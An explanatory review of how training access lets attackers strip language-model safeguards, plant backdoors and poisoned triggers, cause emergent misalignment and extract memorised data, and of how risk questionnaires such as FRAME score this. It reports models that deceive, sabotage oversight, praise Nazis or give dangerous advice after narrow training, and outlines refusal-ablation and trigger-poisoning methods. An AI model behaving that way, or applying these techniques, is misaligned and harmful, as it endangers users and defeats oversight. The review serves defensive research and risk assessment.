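An attacker gains little from a compliant model that gives wrong answers. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, set out to measure how dangerous open-weight models become without their safeguards. Their software, described in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, removes a model's safeguards and tests the model before and after.

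The toolkit can remove safeguards by fine-tuning the model or by refusal ablation. The fine-tuning uses either 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or harmless data, to imitate accidental removal. Refusal ablation finds a direction in which the model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts, then edits the weights so that they can no longer produce activity in that direction. Dombrowski and colleagues call this training-free because it involves no gradient steps, but it still requires training access, as do other direct edits to the weights.

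They then measure knowledge and willingness separately. They test knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which stand in for dangerous expertise but are mild enough that models rarely refuse them. They test willingness by counting how many of 1,111 openly dangerous questions the model answers. They multiply the two rates to get what they call effective dangerous capability, and the safety gap is how much this number rises when the safeguards are removed.

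The smallest Llama-3 model tested, with 1 billion weights, got about 55% of the biology questions right, and the largest, with 405 billion, got about 85%. Suppose both models answer 5% of dangerous questions with safeguards and 95% without them. Removing the safeguards then raises the small model's score from 0.03 to 0.52 and the large model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The gap is about 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one, even though their willingness to answer changed by the same amount.

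Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both families they studied, five Llama-3 models and five Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but compliance in the Llama family rose from under 5% for most models to as much as 95%. The safety gap widened with scale because the larger models had more knowledge to release. With safeguards intact, scores stayed roughly level as the models grew, so a developer who tested only the intact model would not see the danger growing. As far as they could tell from public documents, Meta and Alibaba had tested their models only with safeguards intact.

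The score is rough. Random guessing would get a quarter of four-option questions right, which inflates the small models' scores, so the true effect of scale is probably larger than the measured one. The score would also be too high if a model answered dangerous questions willingly but badly, and there is some reason to suspect this of the fine-tuned models. Their answers to harmless trivia questions typically rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original models' answers, although the loss shrank as models got larger. Refusal ablation caused almost no loss, but the team could not run it on the 405-billion-weight Llama, and they fine-tuned only a compressed version of that model.

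In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the capability premise more directly. They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion weights in nine ways, searching for the most damaging settings each time. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among these attacks, the worst on each model reached at least 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, where compliant, specific and convincing answers score highest. Five of the 21 models were versions that other researchers had hardened against attack. One of the nine methods alters a model's internal activity as it runs instead of its weights, but harmful fine-tuning alone averaged 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were just as easy to alter.

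When Hossain and colleagues dropped the rule and looked only for maximum harmfulness, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. Careless training can badly damage a model, and a high harmfulness score may come from a model too damaged to help anyone. The assumption that the model stays capable is true for an attacker who chooses settings with some care and checks the result.

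Removing a model's refusals can't release an ability it never had. OpenAI tested how capable its open-weight model gpt-oss could become before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model to be as capable as possible at biology and cyberattack tasks, which added skill as well as removing refusals. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this kind of hostile fine-tuning as part of a rigorous release test. The same test on a stronger model could have a less reassuring result, and the widening safety gap suggests that it eventually would.

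### Closed models with a fine-tuning service

The argument also applies to closed models that customers can train. GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights never left OpenAI's servers, but ten training examples were enough to undo its safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning is the real weakness and that limits on releasing weights don't address it. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) similarly advises policymakers to worry less about whether a model is open or closed, because fine-tuning services can narrow the difference in risk.

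Keeping the weights secret does not stop a customer who can train the model from removing its refusals. But the provider of a hosted model still has its external safeguards, and it can close the customer's account or delete the altered model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safeguards on open-weight models as much easier to remove.

### What training adds to a jailbreak

An attacker who wants a single dangerous answer may not need to train the model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI tests in which the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% when the researchers changed only the text it received.

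Training suits an attacker better than a jailbreak when the effect needs to last. A jailbreak has to be in the prompt every time, and the company hosting the model can block it once it becomes known. Changes to the weights persist, and the attacker can pass the altered weights on to people who can then ask their questions without knowing anything about jailbreaks. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 study of how terrorists might misuse AI, found almost no guardrails on open-weight models that had undergone refusal ablation. It also points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

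Training can also make a prompt work when it would otherwise fail. In one 2023 experiment, Qi, Zeng and colleagues used a system prompt that told the model to obey without question. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama often refused anyway. After training on ten examples with no openly harmful content, and with the same system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 87.3% of the test requests, and Llama did so for up to 72.1%. The experiment tested one prompt on two old models, so it doesn't show that training works better than the best available jailbreak.

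An altered model answers plain requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new jailbreak for each one. But some jailbreaks are universal, meaning that one text works on nearly any request, and these offer the same convenience. The advantage of training therefore depends on how hard a universal jailbreak is to find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, compared four leading models and found that the cost of reliably jailbreaking them varied more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Training access would help an attacker most against models like these, although some of their resistance may come from filters outside the weights, which training would not remove.

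Training also adds little if the model doesn't refuse in the first place. In an evaluation published by NIST, US and UK government institutes found that the safeguards on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. The model was limited mainly by its skill. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. An attacker with training access could try to make it more skilled, but that would take far more than ten examples of compliance.

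Training can change more than a model's refusals. It can also plant a backdoor or cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes the model misbehave much more widely.

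## Other harms: hidden behaviour, unintended change and leaked data

Removing a model's refusals mostly harms outsiders, such as the victims of a fraud that the attacker plans with a private copy. Further training can also harm other people who use the model, and people whose writing or personal details it memorised in pre-training. Anyone who can train a copy and query it can harm outsiders or the people whose data it memorised, even if nobody else uses that copy. Other users are at risk only if the altered model reaches them.

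### New and restored capabilities

The clearest evidence of harm outside the laboratory comes from attackers misusing their own copies of a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Many such text models are therefore available, but the count doesn't measure how often people use them to commit crimes. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and OpenAI's gpt-oss has over 3 million downloads a month.

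Adding new abilities takes more than removing refusals does. It requires suitable data, control over the training objective and a lot of computing power. For OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities largely intact. In further training, they also rewarded success at biology or hacking tasks.

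The training helped much more in biology than in hacking. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts' score. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the training had no refusals to remove, because the released model never refused the test tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Without hints, every model in the study, including o3, failed all the simulated network attacks.

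OpenAI placed the retrained model below its "High" risk level in both areas. It also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison alone, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added only a little. They may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could do, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try extra pre-training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

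Open-weight models have since become more capable before any hostile training, as the government evaluation of Kimi K3 showed in 2026. That evaluation used a different simulated network attack from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't comparable, but a reassuring result for gpt-oss in 2025 is weak evidence about newer models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress continued.

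### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a rare word, a long text template, a topic or a switch of language, according to the fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues. An attacker might, for example, train a coding assistant to add a security flaw only when the prompt mentions a certain bank. The training data would pair prompts that mention the bank with flawed code and other prompts with sound code. The loss is lowest when the model writes flawed code for the first group and sound code for the second, so the gradient steps move the model towards that behaviour.

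Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally on ordinary prompts. If a trigger appears in a fraction p of the prompts a tester might send, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000, a tester who sends 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of never setting it off. If the trigger is a long string of random characters, the chance that a test prompt contains it is practically zero, and sending more prompts of the same kind doesn't help. Tests of knowledge and refusals also miss the hidden behaviour, because the attacker has left both unchanged for everyone who doesn't use the trigger.

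To harm others with a backdoor, an attacker needs control over some of the training data and a way to get other people to use the result. Someone who can write to a company's data store or who makes a shared adapter may have both. A customer of a fine-tuning service has much less to gain from a backdoor if nobody else can query the trained model.

The evidence comes mainly from experiments, and the attacks don't always work. Li and colleagues tested a method that plants a backdoor in one language so that it also works in others. Earlier research had reported near-perfect success on larger models, but the method failed completely on the models they tested, which had 1 to 4 billion weights. Casper and colleagues give a reason to expect backdoors in practice: an open-weight model can pass through many people who modify and redistribute it, and any one of them could add harmful behaviour.

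### Clean data that makes a backdoor work

In experiments from 2025, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, however much clean data surrounded them. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can even make the poison work, whereas researchers usually expect it to weaken the poison or make no difference.

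The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion weights. The researchers told one copy to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German but still carried traces of the model that wrote them, which a student model can pick up if it starts from the same weights as its teacher. This effect is called subliminal learning. A fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. A copy fine-tuned on those lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users answered 72% of test questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it mentioned other names.

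The same pattern appeared with other data and other models. Every rate in the table is for prompts or images with the trigger present.

| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Behaviour measured | Poisoned data only | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists (Qwen3-8B) | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number lists (Gemma-3-4b-it) | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
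| Obsolete bird names (Qwen3-8B) | The name Michael | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on graded tasks (Qwen3-8B) | An instruction to satisfy the grader | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled digits (small image classifier) | A white patch in the corner | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Longer training doesn't explain the German result. Clarke and colleagues trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture needed, and still got no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists raised the rate of German to at most 4%. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions brought the rate back to 0%.

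Their explanation is that the poisoned data leave it unclear what the German goes with. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael), and training finds it easier to link German to the task. The backdoor then stays silent in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists. Clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only thing that predicts it. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present:

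L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. With 100,000 closely matched clean examples added, it is 0.76. These values are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but that doesn't test the formula because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants. The formula also can't explain why Gemma learned the backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

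The language models in these experiments were small, the researchers built the poisoned data themselves, and nearly all the training used LoRA, so the numbers may not hold for a leading model. The result still matters because a company could easily make the mistake of training a model on a suspicious batch of data alone, seeing nothing wrong and approving the batch. An attacker might not need to supply the clean examples if the company's own data contain the same kind of task.

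### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, when asked about other subjects, sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The misaligned models scored 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, below the original model's score. As a control, Betley and colleagues trained other models on examples in which the user requested insecure code for educational purposes. These models showed no broad misalignment, so the flawed code alone didn't seem to be the cause.

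In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with a more direct control. For coding and eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance, they trained GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers to the same questions. The incorrect answers caused broad misalignment and the correct ones did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the data. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect on a reasoning model.

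#### Why narrow training spreads

One explanation is that the training strengthens a kind of character the model learned from its pre-training text. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment, including one they called the "toxic persona". Boosting that feature made the original model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by boosting one of these features. The web documents most closely linked to the features were stories about villains and domination.

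This is good evidence that such features can cause misalignment, but it doesn't explain why training strengthens them instead of teaching only the bad car advice. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises Soligo and colleagues' argument that being bad in general is a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than being bad at one task. If so, gradient descent would tend to reach the general solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several training schedules to find a narrower solution. None gave a clearly better-aligned model at a similar training loss, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it.

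#### Doubts about the measurements

Some of the measured emergent misalignment may not be caused by harmful training data. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that after a model was trained on harmless data about aesthetic preferences, 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) met the usual definition of emergent misalignment. An earlier experiment with deliberately bad code had given 4.0%. A rate of a few per cent could therefore reflect a general weakening of safety training or a less capable model, so researchers need a comparison with a model trained on harmless data before they blame the bad data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single overall rate does not show which kinds of misbehaviour produced it.

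Standard tests can also underestimate misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues also found little misalignment on standard questions, but it returned when the prompts resembled the original training data. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Under 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but when they asked for each answer as a Python string, 22.3% were. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

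Training on the educational control examples, which had seemed harmless, also made GPT-4.1 misbehave when a prompt said the task was for educational purposes. In all these cases, the training had in effect created a backdoor with a trigger that nobody chose.

Someone who controls either the training data or the reward can cause emergent misalignment. A company could also cause it by accident, by choosing training data carelessly, and pass the misaligned model on to its customers. Most experiments used artificial datasets, and the evidence is weaker for realistic data. With data written by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. Training that taught a model to cheat on real coding tasks did not make it broadly misaligned, but it did increase deception and sabotage of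 oversight.

### Memorised data

Language models memorise some of their training text, and safety training makes them less likely to repeat it. Further training can undo that, much as it undoes refusals. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to alter ChatGPT. The altered model reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had memorised before the fine-tuning. Researchers usually count a match as memorised text only if it is at least 50 tokens long, about 37 words, because shorter matches can be coincidences.

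Researchers disagree about how much text fine-tuning can extract from a model. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested them on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from a book. Afterwards, the longest exact passages from the three models exceeded 460 words. Models fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, while those fine-tuned on machine-written stories reproduced far less. Liu and colleagues say the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

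Cooper accepts the long passages but rejects that percentage. The percentage includes any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each part of a book. The prompts also described the passage the model was supposed to produce, so a capable model could write some of the short matches from the description alone. Cooper says the proper check is to run the same test on books published after the model's training, which the model could not have memorised.

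The current version of the paper by Liu and colleagues also compares books with text that the models wrote for unrelated books. The average match was 11%, against 49% for the books in the Murakami experiment. Chance therefore doesn't account for the whole effect, but this doesn't settle Cooper's objection, because the prompts for the unrelated books revealed nothing about the book under comparison. Liu and colleagues also found that only 5.6% of the matched words in the Murakami experiment were in runs of more than 50 words, which comes to about 3% of an average book. A few books are very different. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of that length. So fine-tuning can expose long stretches of some books, but the evidence doesn't show that it exposes most of a typical one. It is also an expensive way to read them. Cooper puts the cost of generating the GPT-4o text alone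 at about $11,500, and the prompts can't be written without a copy of each book.

Personal details can resurface too. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small models that had learned people's email addresses and then partly forgotten them. They trained an adapter, without using any real addresses as training data, that raised the number of addresses one model could give from 42 out of 100 to 63. The same adapter did not help a matching model that had never seen the addresses. That model stayed at 13, presumably because some addresses are easy to guess from a name. The attack worked poorly when no pattern connected names and answers, and it gained almost nothing against models explicitly trained to forget the addresses.

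Fine-tuning can make memorised pre-training data harder to extract. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports that 54.9% of the extractable pre-training samples could be retrieved from StarCoder2-15B, a model for writing code, but only 23.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning data can also leak, especially from smaller models. A company that fine-tunes a model on its private code may therefore expose that code to anyone who can query the model.

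An attacker who extracts memorised data this way has to choose the training data and query the trained model, and a fine-tuning service sells both abilities. The email attack also needs the model's token probabilities, which not every service reveals. The experiments on ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Gemini used commercial services, so there is better evidence of this harm outside the laboratory than there is for backdoors, although the people extracting the text were researchers. Cooper reports that people involved in current or planned copyright lawsuits already want to use the results of Liu and colleagues as evidence.

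## Questions that establish whether an attacker can train the model

Extracting memorised data and planting a backdoor require different kinds of access, so an assessor has to choose one possible attacker and ask what that person can do. The developer can always train the model, so asking whether anyone can train it doesn't show whether an attacker could.

### FRAME's questionnaire

FRAME, the risk-scoring method by Shapira and colleagues, works this way. The system's owner describes one attacker in a sentence or two, then answers 33 questions with that attacker in mind. For an online shop whose model ranks product reviews, the attacker was someone who poses as a buyer and submits reviews. Four of the questions describe the system, eleven ask how much damage various outcomes would do, and eighteen concern security. These seven security questions bear most directly on training:

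| What the owner has to say | Answers offered |
|---|---|
| How easily the attacker can compromise the training or retraining data | Very easy to very hard |
| How easily the attacker can compromise the labelling | Very easy to very hard |
| How thoroughly the owner checks the training data | None, basic or extensive |
| How secure the model's parameters are against unauthorised changes | Very insecure to very secure |
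| How often the owner retrains the model | Always to very rarely |
| What feedback the attacker can get during training | Full access, scores, decisions only or none |
| How the owner retrains | By fine-tuning or from scratch |

Poisoned data has no effect until someone trains on it, so the frequency of retraining limits how soon an attack can work and how often the attacker can check the new model and try again. The question about feedback matters because an attacker who sees numerical scores, rather than only final decisions, can tell that a small change helped even when the decision stays the same.

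Shapira and colleagues don't explain why it matters whether the owner fine-tunes the model or retrains it from scratch. The likely reason is that fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so an attacker's earlier changes may survive. Training from scratch discards the old weights, but any poisoned examples still in the data set will affect the new model too. Owners of large language models nearly always fine-tune.

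The owner needs to understand the system but not attacks on machine learning. ChatGPT rewrites each question to fit the owner's description, with mixed results. The general question about labels is how easily the attacker could compromise the labelling procedure, which sounds like a break-in. In the review site's version, the question is how easily they could influence the labels, for example by giving feedback on whether reviews are helpful, which any shopper is allowed to do. But the rewritten question about feedback during training mentions noticing whether a review is shown or hidden, which is feedback from the model after training.

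### From answers to a score

FRAME has a list of attacks and a table of the factors each one needs. Every factor takes its score, from 0 to 1, from one of the owner's answers. The feasibility of attack a is the product of those scores:

F(a) = ∏ Score(f), over every factor f that attack a needs

A data-poisoning attack requires a way to alter the training data, so the formula rules it out when that factor is 0. An evasion attack, in which someone disguises an input so that the finished model misjudges it, doesn't depend on any of the training factors, so a 0 for any of them doesn't change its score.

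Several more steps turn F(a) into a final risk score:

1. FRAME multiplies F(a) by a score for how easily the attacker can deliver the attack. It does this once for digital delivery and once for physical delivery, such as placing an object in front of a sensor.
2. It converts each result to a logarithmic scale and stretches the scale to run from 0 to 1, using N = (log(F + ε) − min) / (max − min). Here ε is a tiny positive number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms among all the attacks.
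3. It multiplies N by the attack's success rate in published experiments, which gives a likelihood, L.
4. It combines the digital and physical likelihoods as 1 − (1 − L₁)(1 − L₂), so 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.6.
5. It multiplies the result by an impact score and by 10, with a maximum of 10.

The published formula for the impact score, ∏(1 − Score(i)), seems to be wrong, since its value falls as the harms get worse. Two harms with a severity of 0.9 each would give a score of 0.01. Shapira and colleagues say the score increases with severity, so they presumably meant one minus this product, which would be 0.99 in this example.

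The stretching in step 2 causes a more serious problem, because it gives the least feasible attack a score of zero even if that attack is possible. Suppose three attacks have feasibility products of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Their logarithms to base 10 are 0, −1 and −2, which become 1, 0.5 and 0. If the owner adds a fourth attack with a product of exactly 0, and ε is one millionth, the lowest logarithm becomes −6. The score of the attack at 0.01 then rises from 0 to 0.67, although nothing about that attack has changed. The stretched scores can rank attacks on one system, but an assessor should use F(a) itself to check whether training access is a risk condition.

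The success rates also fit some systems better than others. They come from a collection of published attacks, and 56% of the papers in it are about computer vision. When the collection has no close match, FRAME uses less similar attacks and gives them less weight. Its estimate for an attack on a chatbot's fine-tuning could therefore rest partly on experiments with image classifiers. The collection's records were also extracted by ChatGPT, and a manual check of 50 found an average accuracy of 0.8.

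### Where the multiplication can mislead

The scores are judgements, and multiplying them magnifies disagreements between assessors. If the five answers from "very easy" to "very hard" were evenly spaced, their scores would be 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. An assessor who rates three factors as "easy" would get a product of 0.42. A colleague who rates all three as "medium" would get 0.125, less than a third as much, although they differ by only one step on each factor.

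Even spacing would also make "very hard" count as impossible. FRAME offers "not possible" as a separate answer only for the two questions about manipulating the finished model's inputs. The scale stops at "very hard" for altering the training data and at "very rarely" for retraining. Scoring those answers 0 rules out attacks that a determined person could carry out, but if they score above 0, the owner of a model that nobody will ever retrain cannot record that. A questionnaire about training access therefore needs "not possible" and "never" as separate answers from "very hard" and "very rarely".

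The product also depends on the number of factors. Eight factors of 0.8 multiply to 0.17, while four multiply to 0.41. FRAME's table lists more factors for poisoning attacks than for evasion attacks, so poisoning attacks get lower products even when every step is equally easy. An assessor could also lower a score by splitting one question into two, without learning anything new.

Multiplication can also go badly wrong when the factors are connected. Suppose an outsider has a one in ten chance of gaining write access to the training data, the same chance of being able to start a training run, and the same chance of being able to put the result into service. With three unrelated obstacles, the chance of passing all of them is one in a thousand. If one administrator's password opens all three, it is one in ten. The general rule is

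P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where P(B | A) is the chance of B once A has happened. With the shared password, the last two terms are both 1. FRAME's scores measure ease rather than probability, but the same error can creep in. Scoring each factor as if the attacker already had the earlier ones avoids it.

A score of zero deserves the most scrutiny because it makes the whole product zero. Assessors usually give a zero because of an access control, such as a rule that ordinary accounts can't start training runs. If there is a 1% chance that a software flaw or a carelessly granted permission defeats the rule, the right score is 0.01, and the attack is unlikely but still possible. The product is the same whether someone tested the control last week or everybody just assumes it is there, so the assessor should record the evidence for each zero and when someone last checked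 it.

### Trials on six systems

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems: the review ranking, an email malware filter, traffic control in a mobile network, the choice of catalogue photographs for a shop, the allocation of a satellite's beams, and product search. People who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire, and in every case they later agreed with the most serious threats that FRAME had identified. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning then discussed each case and rated FRAME's accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average.

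The rankings differed sensibly between systems. The mobile network retrained its model on traffic that malicious phones could send, and FRAME ranked a backdoor planted through that traffic as the top threat, scoring it 7.0. For the satellite, a poisoning attack ranked second at 6.41. No poisoning attack reached the top five for the review ranking or the email filter.

These trials are weak evidence that the scores are right. The specialists saw FRAME's ranking before they gave their opinions, so it may have influenced them. The owners judged a list built from their own answers. Nobody compared the scores with a record of real attacks or asked the specialists to rank the threats independently. None of the six systems was a chatbot or let customers run their own training jobs, so the trials don't test how FRAME would handle a fine-tuning service.

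### Customers who are allowed to train

FRAME may not assess a fine-tuning service well. None of its security questions is directly about whether the attacker can start a training job. The closest one is about how secure the parameters are against unauthorised changes. A customer of a fine-tuning service makes an authorised change, so the provider could truthfully answer "very secure" while customers train the refusals out of their copies. The question about compromising the training data has the same weakness, because a customer who uploads their own file hasn't compromised anything. FRAME's eleven harms cover wrong outputs, leaked data, copied models and wasted computing power, but not the removal of refusals.

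An assessor can turn each attacker capability in NIST's taxonomy of attacks into a question. For generative AI, the taxonomy lists control of the training data, query access, control of outside resources that the model reads, and control of the model. Control of the model explicitly includes changing its parameters through a public fine-tuning interface or openly available weights. NIST links this capability to "fine-tuning circumvention", its term for removing refusals and similar safeguards, and treats enabling misuse as a separate aim for attackers.

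NIST uses a single label for both a customer whose data a provider inspects and a person who has downloaded the weights. The label doesn't specify whether the attacker can choose the settings or see the loss. NIST's list for generative AI also omits control of the source code, which its list for predictive systems includes, so an assessor who used only the generative list could overlook an engineer who can rewrite a reward function.

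OWASP's AI Exchange gives the most help with finding where an attacker could reach the data. It distinguishes data in storage, in transit, at a supplier, and entering through normal use of the product. It also warns that data collected from a running system needs protection there, outside the development environment where a security team might expect to find it. For AI agents, it recommends protecting RLHF feedback and reward functions, and having different people write, review and deploy changes to them. These points suggest good questions about insiders, but the guide gives less attention to a customer whose training job appears entirely legitimate.

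*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, has a category for gaining access to a model. Its July 2026 release describes four ways to do so: querying the model through its interface, using a product built on it, reaching the physical place where its data is collected, and obtaining full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. The category doesn't include having a fine-tuning account. The catalogue mentions further fine-tuning under model poisoning, as something the attacker does rather than a kind of access they must first obtain. It mentions manipulated user feedback under the poisoning of training data, so an assessor who went through only the access category would miss both.

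### An ordered list

These questions combine the useful parts of all four sources. Before answering them, the assessor names one attacker and one set of weights. A company that serves a large model, a cheaper version of it and some customers' adapters should answer them separately for each, much as Shapira and colleagues suggest for systems with several models.

1. Can the attacker add to the training data, or change the examples, labels or ratings in it? This includes data at suppliers and data collected from users. Some data sets are only lists of web addresses, and NIST warn that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace what is there. The assessor should also ask whether the attacker can reach the data after the owner has checked it, since the check is then useless.
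2. Can the attacker start a training run, or count on someone else to start one that uses their data? A scheduled weekly run is enough for someone who can wait a week.
3. Can the attacker choose the objective or the settings? Editing the reward function or the training code counts, and so does picking the number of passes through the data.
4. What can the attacker see during training or between runs? They might see loss values, sample answers, or only the updated model once it is in service.
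5. Can the attacker use the trained model, or get the intended victims to use it?
6. Who else will receive the trained model? It might stay in one customer's account or go to everyone who uses the product.

Each answer should assume that the attacker already has the abilities established by earlier answers, for the reason shown by the shared password example. "Not possible" should always be an allowed answer, with a note of the evidence for it.

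Only three of the answers go into the product:

feasibility = data × starting a run × use of the result

These questions exclude feedback because an attacker who saw nothing during training would otherwise score 0, even if their poisoned data worked perfectly. Who receives the model affects how much harm follows, so it belongs under impact.

An engineer who can edit the reward function but not the data should not score 0. In that case, the assessor should replace the data score with the higher of the scores for data and choice of objective.

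### Four worked cases

The scores in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Attacker | Data | Starting a run | Use of the result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a service that only answers prompts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Applicant to a fine-tuning service that approves its customers | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.32 |
| User who rates the answers of a shared model | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
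| Person who has downloaded open weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The customer of the prompt-only service can write any text and query the model freely, but no training run uses what they write. They can still try a jailbreak, which the product of the scores doesn't measure. If the provider changed its data policy and began to train on customers' conversations, the score for starting a run would rise above 0 without any change to the customer's account, and the case would become more like that of the user who rates answers.

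The applicant to the fine-tuning service could upload almost any data, except what the provider's checks catch, and could query the trained model. Most of the reduction in the product comes from having to win approval. For an approved customer, or a thief who has taken over that customer's account, starting a run scores 1 and the product rises to 0.8. A single row for "customers" would hide this difference, so it helps to name the attacker precisely.

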